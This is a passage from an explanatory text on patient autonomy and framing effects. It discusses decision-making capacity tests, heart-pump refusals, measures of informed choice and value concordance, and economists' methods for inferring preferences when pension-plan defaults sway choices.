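Following a doctor's advice about facts is usually compatible with autonomy. Brown argues that trusting an expert is much like trusting any other good evidence, and that forming beliefs well is part of acting autonomously. But she thinks patients tend to overrate what doctors know. In research she cites, 28 to 40 per cent of doctors got at least one of three simple questions about numbers wrong, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. Many also misjudge how likely a patient with a positive screening test is to have the disease. Patients who know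 this should still usually rely on their doctors, who know more than they do, but they have more reason to seek a second opinion when the evidence is poor or the stakes are high.

The rule is less reliable when the advice depends on values. Brown gives the example of early breast cancer, for which removing the whole breast may be medically as good as removing only the tumour and then giving radiation. A doctor who recommends one of them may be expressing a preference about appearance or convenience that the patient does not share. In the case behind the *Montgomery* ruling, an obstetrician did not tell her patient about the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, because she expected the patient to ask for a caesarean and did not think that was in the patient's interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. Before following advice,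 a patient can therefore ask whether another good doctor might advise something else, and what the choice would depend on.

Buying a familiar brand is a version of the recognition heuristic. It serves shoppers well when good products become well known, but badly when a brand is familiar mainly because its maker advertises heavily. Painkillers are a good test because a shop's own version usually contains the same active ingredient as the famous brand. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015) found that American shoppers chose the national brand for 26 per cent of their headache remedies, while pharmacists did so for only 9 per cent. If pharmacists want much the same from a headache pill as everyone else, shoppers made roughly two-thirds of those brand purchases because they didn't know the cheaper pill was as good.

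## Judging whether one person's decision is their own

Comparing shoppers with pharmacists gives a rough idea of how many people buy a famous painkiller by mistake, but not which ones. A doctor has to judge a single patient, often in one conversation. Ruth's case is a useful test of the available methods, because she refused the blood thinner after her neighbour had a bleed, even though she would far rather have a bleed than a stroke.

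### Tests of decision-making capacity

Most American doctors judge decision-making capacity by four abilities that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in 1988: understanding (grasping what the doctor has said), appreciation (accepting that it is true of one's own case), reasoning (comparing the options) and communication (making the decision known). A doctor might ask Ruth to explain the drug in her own words, to say what she thinks could happen without it, and to describe how she decided. Appreciation goes further than understanding, because a man may correctly explain what gangrene does and still deny that he has it.

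Decision-making capacity is specific to a decision, so someone may be able to decide about a broken bone but not about cancer treatment. Assessors need a threshold because the abilities involved come in degrees but the verdict is yes or no. They presume that adults have capacity unless there is good evidence against it. In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, the philosophers Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults, 26 per cent of medical inpatients and 68 per cent of people with learning disabilities.

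In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a person to be able to understand the information, retain it long enough to decide, "use or weigh" it, and communicate the decision. Pugh notes that the Act does not mention appreciation or require people to weigh information rationally. Unlike the American test, the Act counts an inability as incapacity only if it results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

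The "use or weigh" condition matters most when someone knows the facts but cannot use them to make the decision. In one case, a judge found that a woman with anorexia could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, because her fear of gaining weight overpowered all her other thoughts.

Ruth passes both tests. She repeats the figures, agrees that they apply to her, and refuses the drug, giving a reason. Appelbaum and Grisso's reasoning condition is mainly about whether a patient's conclusions follow from her premises, and Ruth's refusal follows from her belief that a bleed is more likely than a stroke. A persistent assessor might notice that this belief contradicts the figures she has just repeated. In England that would still not show incapacity, because people with healthy minds also judge by vivid examples. A test strict enough to detect such biases would also fail a great many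 ordinary adults, who would then lose the right to decide for themselves.

### Patients who declined a heart pump

A left ventricular assist device is a pump that surgeons implant in people with severe heart failure, and it is the main alternative to a transplant. A cable runs out through the skin to batteries that the patient has to keep charged. In a study of a new risk calculator, clinicians gave each candidate a personal estimate of their chances of surviving one and two years with and without the pump. Researchers later interviewed the patients about what they remembered and how they had decided. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (2024) describes some of these patients who refused the pump and whom clinicians could reasonably regard as having capacity.

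| Estimate without the pump | What the patient said | Bias the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of surviving one year | A truck could kill him while he changed a tyre, and "Everything's a risk" | Poor judgement of risk |
| 50% chance of dying within one year | "I didn't really want to know" | Too little weight on future benefits |
| 40% chance of surviving two years | "That's not me", about the tubes, wires and batteries | Underestimating the ability to adapt |
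| Not reported | An infection where the cable enters the body would "haunt me" | Fixing on one drawback |

The first two patients remembered their figures accurately, so testing their understanding would have revealed nothing wrong. The researchers conclude that biases like these can impair autonomy without removing capacity. That general claim is plausible, but it is less certain that these particular patients were biased.

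The man who mentioned the tyre is the most likely to be mistaken. He had about a 40 per cent chance of dying within a year, and the chance of a truck killing him at the roadside is far smaller. But people also say such things when they have made peace with dying. An interviewer could ask whether he would still change the tyre if 40 in every 100 people who did so died. If he would call for help instead, he does not regard the two risks as alike.

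The second patient had only recently received her diagnosis, led an active life and kept mentioning how well she felt. The researchers think present bias led her to give the immediate burden of surgery more weight than the later benefit. She may instead have doubted that an estimate for people with heart failure applied to her, because she felt so healthy. That would be a failure of appreciation, which a capacity test is supposed to detect. To find out, someone would have to ask her whether she believed the estimate applied to her.

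"That's not me" is the hardest remark to interpret. The researchers treat it as a bad forecast, since many people who receive the pump get used to it. It could also express a value, because a person may expect to be reasonably cheerful with the pump and still not want to live attached to a machine. It would help to ask the patient whether he would accept the pump if he were sure of getting used to it within six months. If he would, his refusal rests on a forecast, and other patients' experience is relevant. If he would still refuse, evidence that patients adapt does not address his reason.

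The remark may be right even as a forecast. In *The heart in a bag*, a set of interviews with patients and their caregivers, one patient describes a "relationship of love and hate" with a device that saved his life but feels intrusive. A caregiver says her patient still does not accept his device.

The researchers also looked for bias in refusals. A patient who accepted the pump because a neighbour had done well with it would be using Ruth's shortcut, but clinicians who favoured the pump would have little reason to question her. Some evidence suggests that better information does not generally lead patients to accept the pump. In *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy* (2018), six American hospitals introduced decision aids and trained their staff to use them with patients considering a permanent pump. Patients knew more after the change,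 and 54 per cent had a pump within six months, compared with 80 per cent before. So we cannot assume that someone who declines a pump would accept it if she reasoned better.

### What an ideal chooser would do

In 2005 the philosopher J. D. Trout proposed that an intervention is paternalistic if it conflicts with what a fully informed and unbiased decision maker would choose. By the same standard, a patient's own choice fails to serve her if she would choose differently with full information and no biases. This standard works well for Ruth because her aims are clear, and correcting her estimate of the risk of bleeding would lead her to take the drug.

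Levy objects that "fully informed" has several meanings. Suppose a patient with gangrene refuses an amputation because he is sure that he would be miserable afterwards, and his doctor tells him that most people adapt better than they expect. "Fully informed" could mean that he has heard this, that he has understood it, or that it has changed his attitude to the operation as much as it should. His refusal already passes the test on the first meaning, but on the third he passes only after giving adaptation its full weight, and by then he may well have agreed to the operation. Two doctors could therefore apply the same test and reach opposite verdicts. Levy also doubts that the test identifies anything morally important. He thinks doctors should ask whether they are helping patients to live by their own values, whether or not someone would call the help paternalistic.

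The idea of a fully informed counterpart also runs into difficulty with the heart patient who did not want to know her figures. Capable patients have a right not to receive medical information, and some people sincerely prefer not to know when they are likely to die. Her counterpart would already know the figures, so its choices cannot show how much her peace of mind is worth to her. An ideal chooser would not help Martin much either, because he remains undecided between comfort and time even with all the facts.

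### Being glad afterwards

Another approach is to wait and see whether the person stands by the decision. Levy supports giving patients several days to reconsider, but doubts that this would help much on its own, because people tend to justify what they have already chosen. In an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956, women rated household appliances, chose one of two that they had rated similarly, and then rated them all again. They now rated the chosen appliance higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and usually explain it by the discomfort of remembering the good points of what one gave up.

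Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed that experiments of this kind can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so a woman's choice also reveals which appliance she already slightly preferred, and her second ratings may reflect only that. A meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues (2021) of experiments designed to avoid this problem still found that choosing changes preferences. A patient who confirms her decision a week later may therefore be reporting a preference that came from making it.

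Adaptation has a similar result over a longer period. Two heart patients might have the same values and the same doubts, but one accepts the pump after a persuasive talk with a surgeon and the other declines it. A year later, the first has got used to the batteries and is glad to be alive, and the second is glad to have avoided the operation. If later endorsement proved that a choice was the person's own, both choices would qualify, although the patients' shared values cannot have favoured both options. Patients who decline the pump and die within the year cannot be asked whether they still endorse their choice.

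Regret can mislead too. If Ruth took the drug and became the 1 patient in 100 who has a serious bleed because of it, she might regret a decision that suited her values. However, self-justification and adaptation both push people towards contentment with their choices. Regret is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than contentment is of a good decision, provided the person's luck was no worse than she had expected.

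### Deciding by one's own values

Pugh would include the patient's values in the test of capacity. For him, weighing information means working out how it bears on what one values and deciding accordingly. He uses the case of Andrea, who has clinical depression, to show a gap in the current tests. She understands her treatment options and can compare how well they work, but she is convinced, against clear evidence, that everyone despises her and that her life has no worth. She regards all the information as irrelevant because she doesn't care what happens to her. Pugh thinks she can meet the conditions of the Mental Capacity Act but cannot choose autonomously, because she cannot see herself as having any reason to pursue her own good.

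Critics worry that a standard like this would reserve autonomy for clever or reflective people. Pugh answers that being rational in his sense only requires being able to pursue something because you believe you have reason to, which most people can do without being especially intelligent. The reasons can come from love or other emotions, and they don't have to seem good to anyone else. He accepts that some patients who pass the current tests would fail his, but he thinks the current tests are at fault.

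The larger problem is applying the standard. Doctors can assess understanding and appreciation through structured interviews, but they have no comparable tool for checking whether a decision follows from a patient's values. They might instead judge by the diagnosis, or by whether they agree with the decision. Critics of the English courts' approach to anorexia fear that judges already do something like this when they assume that anorexic patients act under compulsion. Pugh proposes treating a surprising decision as a reason to ask more questions, or, in a phrase he quotes from the bioethicist Colin Gavaghan, as a "warning flag rather than a stop sign".

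Ruth would still pass a capacity test that includes values. Capacity is an ability, and she is able to decide by her values, as she would probably show if her doctor asked her to compare a stroke with a bleed. But she did not use that ability when she refused the drug. Such a test can therefore miss a decision that goes against the patient's values.

### Foreign desires

Tests of authenticity concern where a desire comes from and how well it fits the person. Ahlin Marceta (2020), in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, applies a theory meant for patients whose medical condition may lead them to make harmful decisions. On this theory, outsiders may judge a desire inauthentic to the extent that it departs from the identity the person has developed over time and has causes alien to them.

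In one of Ahlin Marceta's examples, a 40-year-old man suddenly developed a sexual interest in children. Doctors found a brain tumour, and the interest disappeared when they removed it and returned when the tumour grew back. Both factors are plainly present in this case. In an invented case, a ballet dancer named Anna, who loves dancing more than anything, refuses minor surgery on her injured leg, knowing that she may eventually lose the leg. Her refusal conflicts with everything her doctor knows about her, but nobody knows what caused it. He concludes that the doctor must not call it inauthentic. Requiring a known alien cause protects people who have changed their minds, such as Jaworska's patient at the end of life.

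A patient with anorexia told researchers that she hadn't minded dying "as long as I died thin". Many such patients understand their condition and can reason about treatment, so a capacity test may find nothing wrong. Ahlin Marceta argues that his theory can help in such cases, though he also identifies six kinds of problem it cannot settle. One concerns people whose desires are so unstable that they ask staff to medicate them by force and refuse the drug minutes later. Another concerns Tess, a depressed woman who felt like herself on the antidepressant Prozac and told her psychiatrist "I'm not myself" months after stopping it. If a desire must be free of outside causes to be authentic, the desires Tess had on Prozac are the doubtful ones, but she thinks the opposite.

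The theory does not cover ordinary biases either. Ruth's refusal conflicts with a wish she has held for years, but the cause of the refusal is not alien to her, because she regularly judges risks by vivid examples, as everybody does. If "alien" covered every mental shortcut, a large share of anyone's desires would be inauthentic, including many that they are glad to have.

### Measuring informed choice

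Researchers who study screening programmes need a measure they can apply to thousands of people. The psychologist Theresa Marteau and colleagues published the best-known one in 2001. Under this measure, a choice is informed if the person has adequate knowledge and acts in line with her attitude to the test, having it if her attitude is positive and declining it if negative. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* reports that 17 of 33 studies in one review of reproductive screening used this measure.

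*Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of a scan for physical abnormalities in the fetus, measured women's knowledge, attitude and deliberation. Women judged whether six statements about the scan were true, and four correct answers counted as good knowledge. They also rated the scan from 1 to 5 on four scales, such as frightening to not frightening. A total above 14 counted as a positive attitude and a total below 10 as a negative one. The following invented example leaves out deliberation.

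| | Correct answers (of 6) | Attitude (4 to 20) | Had the scan? | Informed choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | 5 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Clara | 5 | 8 | Yes | No, because she acted against her attitude |
| Dora | 3 | 17 | Yes | No, because she knew too little |

One more correct answer would change Dora's result, and another study might set a different threshold. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, the plan for a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, defines adequate knowledge as the score that the best-informed 30 per cent reached at the start. If three in ten women had answered all six questions about the scan correctly, the same rule would set the threshold at six, and none of the four women would count as having made an informed choice.

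Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation*, criticise both the thresholds and the reduction of informed choice to a yes or no. The Danish study *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* avoided the problem by reporting knowledge and attitudes on their full scales, without combining them into one result. This is more accurate for comparing groups, but it does not classify any one person's choice as informed or uninformed.

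Better thresholds would not help Clara. She may have scored 8 because she finds the scan frightening, difficult and not at all reassuring, but had it anyway because she wanted to know the result. That would be a considered decision, yet the measure classes it as a failure. The measure would count Ruth's choice as informed, because she knows the figures, has a negative attitude to the drug and refuses it. But her neighbour's bleed produced both the attitude and the refusal, so comparing the two cannot reveal her mistake.

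### Value concordance

Value concordance, the agreement between a person's choice and their stated values, comes closer to what Schwab meant by effective autonomy. A researcher would ask Ruth how much she cares about avoiding a stroke, avoiding a bleed and not having to take tablets every day, rather than what she thinks of the drug. If she rated the three goals 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, taking the drug would match her values better than refusing it, given the true risks, and her refusal would count as a mismatch.

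Researchers need a rule to say which option matches a patient's ratings. They often derive one statistically, by working out how ratings relate to the treatments a group of patients chose, and then check whether each person received the treatment that the pattern predicts. This makes other patients' behaviour the standard. If most people with Ruth's ratings had also refused the drug because bleeding frightened them, the model would predict refusal, and her decision would count as concordant. A rule based on the actual risks avoids this, but then the researcher has to decide how to weigh a rating of 10 for strokes against a 5 for bleeds. Karen Winn, Elissa Ozanne and Karen Sepucha (2015) reviewed studies of concordance and found that researchers defined and calculated it in many different ways.

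There is some evidence that such measures capture something useful. Sepucha and colleagues (2018) followed patients deciding whether to have surgery for hip, knee or back problems. Those who were well informed and received the treatment they preferred later reported a better quality of life and less regret. The multiple sclerosis researchers also say that, in earlier trials, patients whose choices counted as informed were more likely to act on their preferences. But researchers cannot randomly assign patients to make good decisions, and well-informed patients may also be healthier or have better doctors. Checking a measure against regret also brings back the problem that people tend to approve of whatever they chose.

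After the hospitals in the heart pump trial introduced decision aids, patients' stated values agreed better with the treatment they reported choosing at one month, but not with the treatment they had actually received by six months. Regret and uncertainty about the decision did not differ. People with advanced heart failure can become too ill for surgery, or so ill that they need it at once, so the treatment they receive may not match their values even if nobody chose badly.

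Patients may also adjust their stated values to fit a decision they have already made. If Ruth answered after refusing, she might rate avoiding a bleed at 9. Asking beforehand reduces this problem, but a patient who has just learned of the choice may not have worked out what she values.

### Authenticity against sovereignty

Beauchamp and Childress describe judgements of capacity as a gate that separates people whose decisions doctors should accept from those whose decisions they need not accept. Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, argues that these judgements mix up two concerns, authenticity and sovereignty. Authenticity, in his sense, concerns whether a choice or outcome fits the person's deep commitments, and sovereignty concerns whether the person controls what is properly hers to control.

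He separates concern for authenticity from concern for sovereignty with two pairs of cases. In the first, which illustrates authenticity, Pat and Chris both arrive at hospital unconscious and needing blood. Pat would agree to a transfusion, but Chris is a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid it. Although neither is deciding anything, respect for their autonomy gives doctors a reason to treat Pat and a reason not to treat Chris. In the second, which illustrates sovereignty, Sally and Hugo have both started a low-carbohydrate diet, and a colleague offers to fetch their lunch. Sally asks for a salad and Hugo for a large sandwich. Even if their deep commitments are identical, the colleague has a reason to bring Hugo the sandwich because his lunch is his to choose.

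Neither concern depends on capacity. Chris still has his religious commitments while unconscious. Schwan also describes Dilara, whose dementia leaves her unable to understand the basics of dialysis, and who refuses it because she wants her blood to stay in her body. Her decision concerns her own body, and forcing treatment on her would override it, even if saving her life might justify that. Schwan concludes that capacity matters as evidence, because people who understand and reason well are more likely to choose what fits their commitments. Following their decisions therefore usually satisfies both concerns.

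Research on biases makes capacity weaker evidence of authenticity, because the more often capable people choose against their own values, the less a doctor can infer from their capacity. The research does not weaken their sovereignty. Ruth's capacity does not resolve the conflict between authenticity, which favours giving her the drug, and sovereignty, which favours leaving her alone.

Schwan tests the gate, which has doctors follow a patient's choice only if the patient has capacity, with two cancer patients. Jill has capacity and Jack does not. Both choose chemotherapy over comfort care, and we are to suppose we know for certain that this conflicts with their deep commitments. The gate would treat the two choices differently, but Schwan argues that the patients are alike as far as autonomy is concerned. He admits that doctors rarely if ever know a patient's commitments for certain. In a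 real hospital, Jill's choice would make her doctor doubt what he thought he knew about her, and Jack's would do so much less, so capacity would still matter as evidence. Schwan also allows that the gate might be the best workable policy, provided that people acknowledge its drawbacks.

Fogal and Schwan go further and propose abandoning the concept of capacity in medical ethics. They mainly object to the common practice of requiring greater abilities when more is at stake. They imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who have the same moderate paranoia and the same abilities, and who both refuse to have an infected toe amputated. Hansel has other illnesses, and another infection would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat one in Gretel. Under the usual practice, Gretel has capacity and Hansel may not. Fogal and Schwan agree that doctors should accept only Gretel's refusal,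 but they deny that Hansel's is any less autonomous. In their view, doctors are overruling Hansel's autonomous choice for his own good and presenting this as a finding about his abilities.

Another odd result of raising the threshold with the stakes is that a patient may count as able to accept an operation but unable to refuse it, although she has to weigh the same information either way. Defenders of this approach say that mistakes about capacity matter more when a decision is dangerous. Pugh replies that with a higher threshold, fewer people who cannot decide will pass but more people who can decide will fail, and that being wrongly overruled is also worse when more is at stake. He would prefer assessors to gather more evidence in risky cases without raising the threshold.

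Fogal and Schwan want to replace capacity with a graded measure of autonomy alone, which doctors would openly weigh against the patient's welfare and values. They have not yet built this measure. Its effect on people like Ruth would depend on the score at which doctors stopped weighing autonomy against other things. If every bias lowered a patient's score, and a low score made it easier to overrule her, doctors could find grounds for overruling almost anyone. Fogal and Schwan allow for a level above which a patient's decision always stands, and say that most adults should be able to reach it. Ruth would presumably reach it, so her refusal would stand, though her doctor would still have a reason to ask her about strokes.

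## Finding what people prefer when the frame changes their choice

An employer setting up a pension plan has to decide whether to enroll new staff automatically or have them sign up. To decide well, the employer needs to know how many of them want to be in the plan. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result revealed preference. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear, they conclude that she prefers the apple. But far more workers join a pension plan when they are enrolled automatically and can opt out than when they have to sign up. Similar workers then seem to want different things depending on the enrollment rule, so economists have to ask how much they can still learn about preferences from these choices.

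### Choices that hold in every frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between the two changes with the frame, they leave the pair unranked.

A student might pay at most $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number and at most $56 after thinking of a high one. She would buy it at $10 and decline it at $60 whichever number she thought of, so she is better off buying at $10 and keeping her money at $60. At $40 she would buy it only after thinking of the high number, and by this rule neither buying nor declining is a mistake.

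The rule never overrules a choice, because whatever the person picks, in any frame, can't rank below another option available to her. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the rankings can't be circular. If A ranks above B and B above C, then C never ranks above A. An adviser who used circular rankings could charge someone for a series of "improvements" that left her where she started.

This cautious rule often leaves options unranked. Ruth books a check-up a month ahead but stays at home on the day, so the rule ranks neither going nor staying above the other. O'Donoghue and Rabin would favor the choice she made when booking. Bernheim and Rangel reply that choices alone can't show which one should count, since someone could equally argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close.

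To get more answers, an economist can discard choices that people made in a misleading frame. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and are hit by cars coming from the right. Their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore what these visitors do when they overlook the traffic and rely on what they do when they notice it. They call a choice a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and it contradicts her choices in other situations. A situation might be suspect because the person admits she misunderstood something, or because a simple test shows that she missed a crucial fact.

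Some of the lung cancer choices in Milan would fail such a test because participants had plainly misread the death figures. An economist could exclude the choices made under the original death wording, which would remove most of the conflict. The students who valued a mug more highly as sellers than as choosers understood both questions, so the test would exclude neither valuation.

We can't determine what a person prefers by taking the choice they make in most frames. Anyone can change which choice is most common by inventing more frames of one kind, and an unusual frame may be the only clear one.

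### When each person chooses only once

Applying the rule to one person requires knowing what she would choose in each frame. But most workers start a job under only one default, so nobody sees what they would have done under the other. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows that researchers can still learn something about the group's preferences.

Suppose 30 per cent of new workers join a plan when they have to opt in, and 80 per cent are in it when they have to opt out. If a default only ever pulls people towards it, the 30 per cent who join against the default would also stay in under opt-out, and the 20 per cent who leave under opt-out would also stay out under opt-in. Goldin and Reck call these workers, who make up half the group, consistent, and 60 per cent of them (30 out of 50) prefer the plan. The other half take whichever option is the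 default.

In general, if a share *Y₀* takes an option when the frame works against it and a share *Y₁* takes it when the frame favours it, then

share of the group who choose consistently = *Y₀* + 1 − *Y₁*

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = *Y₀* / (*Y₀* + 1 − *Y₁*)

The calculation rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail in a pension plan |
|---|---|
| The frame doesn't change what people want | Workers take the default as advice and want the plan because of it |
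| Which frame people face has nothing to do with how they would choose | The firm changes the default just as it starts hiring older workers, who are keener to save |
| People who would choose the same in both frames want what they choose | Some workers refuse to save under either default because they give too much weight to spending now |
| The frame never pushes anyone the opposite way | Some workers resent being steered, and leave any plan their employer puts them in but join if left alone |

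If the fourth assumption fails, the estimate is too close to 50 per cent. For example, if 10 per cent of the group do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, they account for 10 of the 30 who join under opt-in and 10 of the 20 who leave under opt-out. That leaves 20 truly consistent workers who want the plan and 10 who don't, so 67 per cent of them prefer it, rather than the estimated 60 per cent.

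Even if all four assumptions hold, the 60 per cent describes only the half of workers who choose consistently. The workers who follow the default might all want the plan or might all prefer to be out of it. The share of the whole group who prefer the plan therefore lies anywhere from 30 per cent (30 + 0) to 80 per cent (30 + 50). These are the two enrolment rates the researchers started with, so the more workers follow the default, the less the researchers learn about what the group prefers.

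A single figure of 60 per cent depends on assuming that the followers resemble everyone else. People are more likely to act against a default if they feel strongly about the choice or have time and confidence to spare. If either kind of person also tends to want the plan more or less than others do, the 60 per cent is wrong for the group.

### A company pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm, using records that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had first studied in 2001. Until April 1998 new employees had to opt in to the firm's pension plan, and after that the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. It added 50 cents to every dollar that employees saved, up to 6 per cent of their pay. Under opt-in 49.1 per cent of employees joined the plan. Under opt-out 85.9 per cent were in it and 14.1 per cent were not. Consistent choosers,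 who would make the same choice under either rule, therefore made up 63.2 per cent of employees, and 77.7 per cent of them preferred the plan.

The firm didn't assign the defaults at random, but employees hired before and after the change were similar in age, sex, race and pay. Enrolment was also higher under opt-out in every subgroup that Goldin and Reck examined, as expected if the default pushes everyone in the same direction.

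The table shows how the estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about those who follow the default.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer the plan (%) | Share of all employees who prefer it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 49 to 86 |
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 78 | 78 |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of similar age, sex, race and pay | 71 | 75 |
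| They follow it because the choice matters too little to them to be worth the effort | 56 | 69 |

The estimate in the second row is probably too high. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 40 points more likely to prefer the plan. Since better-paid employees are overrepresented among consistent choosers, the followers probably want the plan less than the consistent choosers do. The last two rows adjust for this in different ways, and in both, most followers still prefer the plan.

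Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred to stay out of the plan. They may have had a good reason, because employees kept the firm's contributions only if they worked there for two years. In groups where more people left within that time, fewer consistent choosers wanted the plan. But present bias could also lead young, low-paid workers to refuse under either default, and Goldin and Reck's method would then misclassify the bias as a preference.

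This result is hard to use for picking a default. Consistent choosers get what they want under either default, though they may have to fill in a form. The default decides the outcome only for the followers, and we can't tell from enrolment figures alone what followers want.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein offer a different standard for choosing a frame, which is that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) defends this standard and separates easy cases from hard ones. In one easy case, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. In another, Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and frightening pictures on the packet help him do it. Both men wanted the result before the nudge and are glad of it afterwards, so these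 nudges clearly meet the standard.

People may judge a choice differently before and after someone tries to influence it. For example, Jonathan likes to make phone calls while driving until some vivid warnings persuade him to stop. Before the warnings, he would have objected to anyone trying to change his habit, but afterwards he cannot imagine why people do it. His later judgement deserves more weight if the warnings taught him how dangerous the calls were than if they only made him feel uneasy. Sunstein suggests that such cases may call for a direct inquiry into what makes the person's life go better.

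Other people have no earlier judgement to consult. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and does not want to switch. Had the employer enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that instead. Thomas is unsure about an operation and will follow his doctor's advice for or against it, because the doctor stresses what he could lose by doing otherwise. Mary and Thomas would judge themselves better off either way, so nobody can use their judgement to decide which way to nudge them.

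Sunstein concedes this but argues that the standard still rules out some nudges. If Mary hated the cheap plan once she was in it, enrolling her would have failed the standard. To choose among the remaining nudges, he would look directly at people's welfare or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. He is uneasy about relying on contentment alone, and recalls that at the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* the hero loves Big Brother.

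*'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Sugden, 2017) argues that Thomas had no stable preference before the nudge and may have none afterwards by which to judge it. Sunstein treats the nudge as changing Thomas's preference and leaving him with a settled view. But if Thomas's preference depends on the frame, it will still do so after the nudge. Shortly before the operation, he might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein therefore need the idea of a hidden true preference, which he and his colleagues reject along with the inner rational agent.

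They also disagree about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden objects that the question is very easy to agree with, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week by pressing a "panic button", or roughly one customer in 900. We can infer little from this about people with a gambling problem, since most customers may not have one and some who do may not admit it.

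Sugden's argument is strongest against using the standard to choose between two frames for Thomas. It barely weakens the standard in Luke's case, as Sugden agrees. Sunstein has since accepted a larger gap in the standard. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), he and the philosopher L. A. Paul argue that the standard gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

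### What a planner would need to know

A further objection is that whoever designs the frame may not know enough to correct people's biases. In the 1930s and 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, such as what a particular factory can produce. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) applies this argument to policies that correct biases. A policymaker would have to know people's true preferences and how strong each bias is. She would also have to know what people already do to control themselves, whether her policy would weaken those efforts, how biases interact, and how much all this varies from person to person.

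An inconsistency in someone's choices doesn't show which choice reflects her preferences. Rizzo and Whitman describe someone who would rather have $100 in two years than $85 in one, but who takes the $85 when the year is up. She treats money a year later as worth 90 per cent as much when both dates are in the future, but 80 per cent as much when one of them is today. A policymaker could make her consistent by holding her to either rate. At 90 per cent she should always wait ($90 against $85), and at 80 per cent she should never wait ($80 against $85).

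In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) criticise the idea of learning what people prefer from "consistent choosers", whose choices don't change with the frame. A sensible person may follow a default because she takes it as a recommendation or wants to save herself trouble, so the label wrongly suggests that everyone else is confused. Consistent or well-informed people may also want different things from everyone else. Someone on a low income might still need the money now even if she understood pensions perfectly. Making people choose actively doesn't remove their other biases either, and removing only one bias can make a decision worse. For example, someone who is impatient but overconfident about the rewards of hard work may work about as much as she should, and correcting only her overconfidence could lead her to work too little.

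Goldin and Reck partly answer these objections. Their method doesn't require people who follow the default to be irrational, since a worker can prefer the retirement plan and still reasonably decide that joining isn't worth the paperwork. They also doubt that employees took the default as advice. If employees had, those who were not automatically enrolled might have moved their contributions to the default rate, but they did not. Goldin and Reck adjust for the differences between people that they can observe and otherwise report a range.

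The last answer doesn't resolve most of Rizzo and Whitman's objection, because age, sex, race and pay are poor guides to how badly someone needs money this month. But an employer who accepts the objection still has to use some default, and not knowing what employees prefer is no better a reason for opt-in than for opt-out. The objection is stronger against a tax or a ban, which people can't opt out of, and Rizzo and Whitman say that more coercive policies carry a heavier burden of proof. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein also argues for humility and for a working presumption that people's choices deserve respect.

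### What the method leaves open about one person

By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, about 34 of every 77 patients who left the comfort mark in place in Halpern's 2013 experiment did so because it was already there. Grace is one of the 34, but her form looks the same as the other 76. Her doctor could work out that a patient who left the mark in place had a slightly better than even chance of choosing comfort without it, but could learn nothing more from the form.

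Even if we knew that Grace had followed the mark, we still wouldn't know what she wanted, since some people who follow it get the care they prefer. The method fits Martin even less well. Goldin and Reck assume that everybody prefers one option to the other, so they would count him as wanting either comfort or more time, though he hasn't decided between them.

A patient who crosses out the mark is easier to classify. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, she would have made the same choice on either form, so the default did not decide it, though some other bias may have. Suppose Ruth's clinic prescribed the blood thinner to half its patients unless they declined, and to the other half only if they asked. Ruth, thinking of her neighbour's bleed, would go without the drug in either half. The clinic would count her as a consistent chooser who prefers not to take it, although she dreads a stroke far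 more than a bleed. Her doctor would be more likely to find the mistake by asking how many patients in 100 she expects the drug to harm.

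## How consumer law decides whether a choice was free

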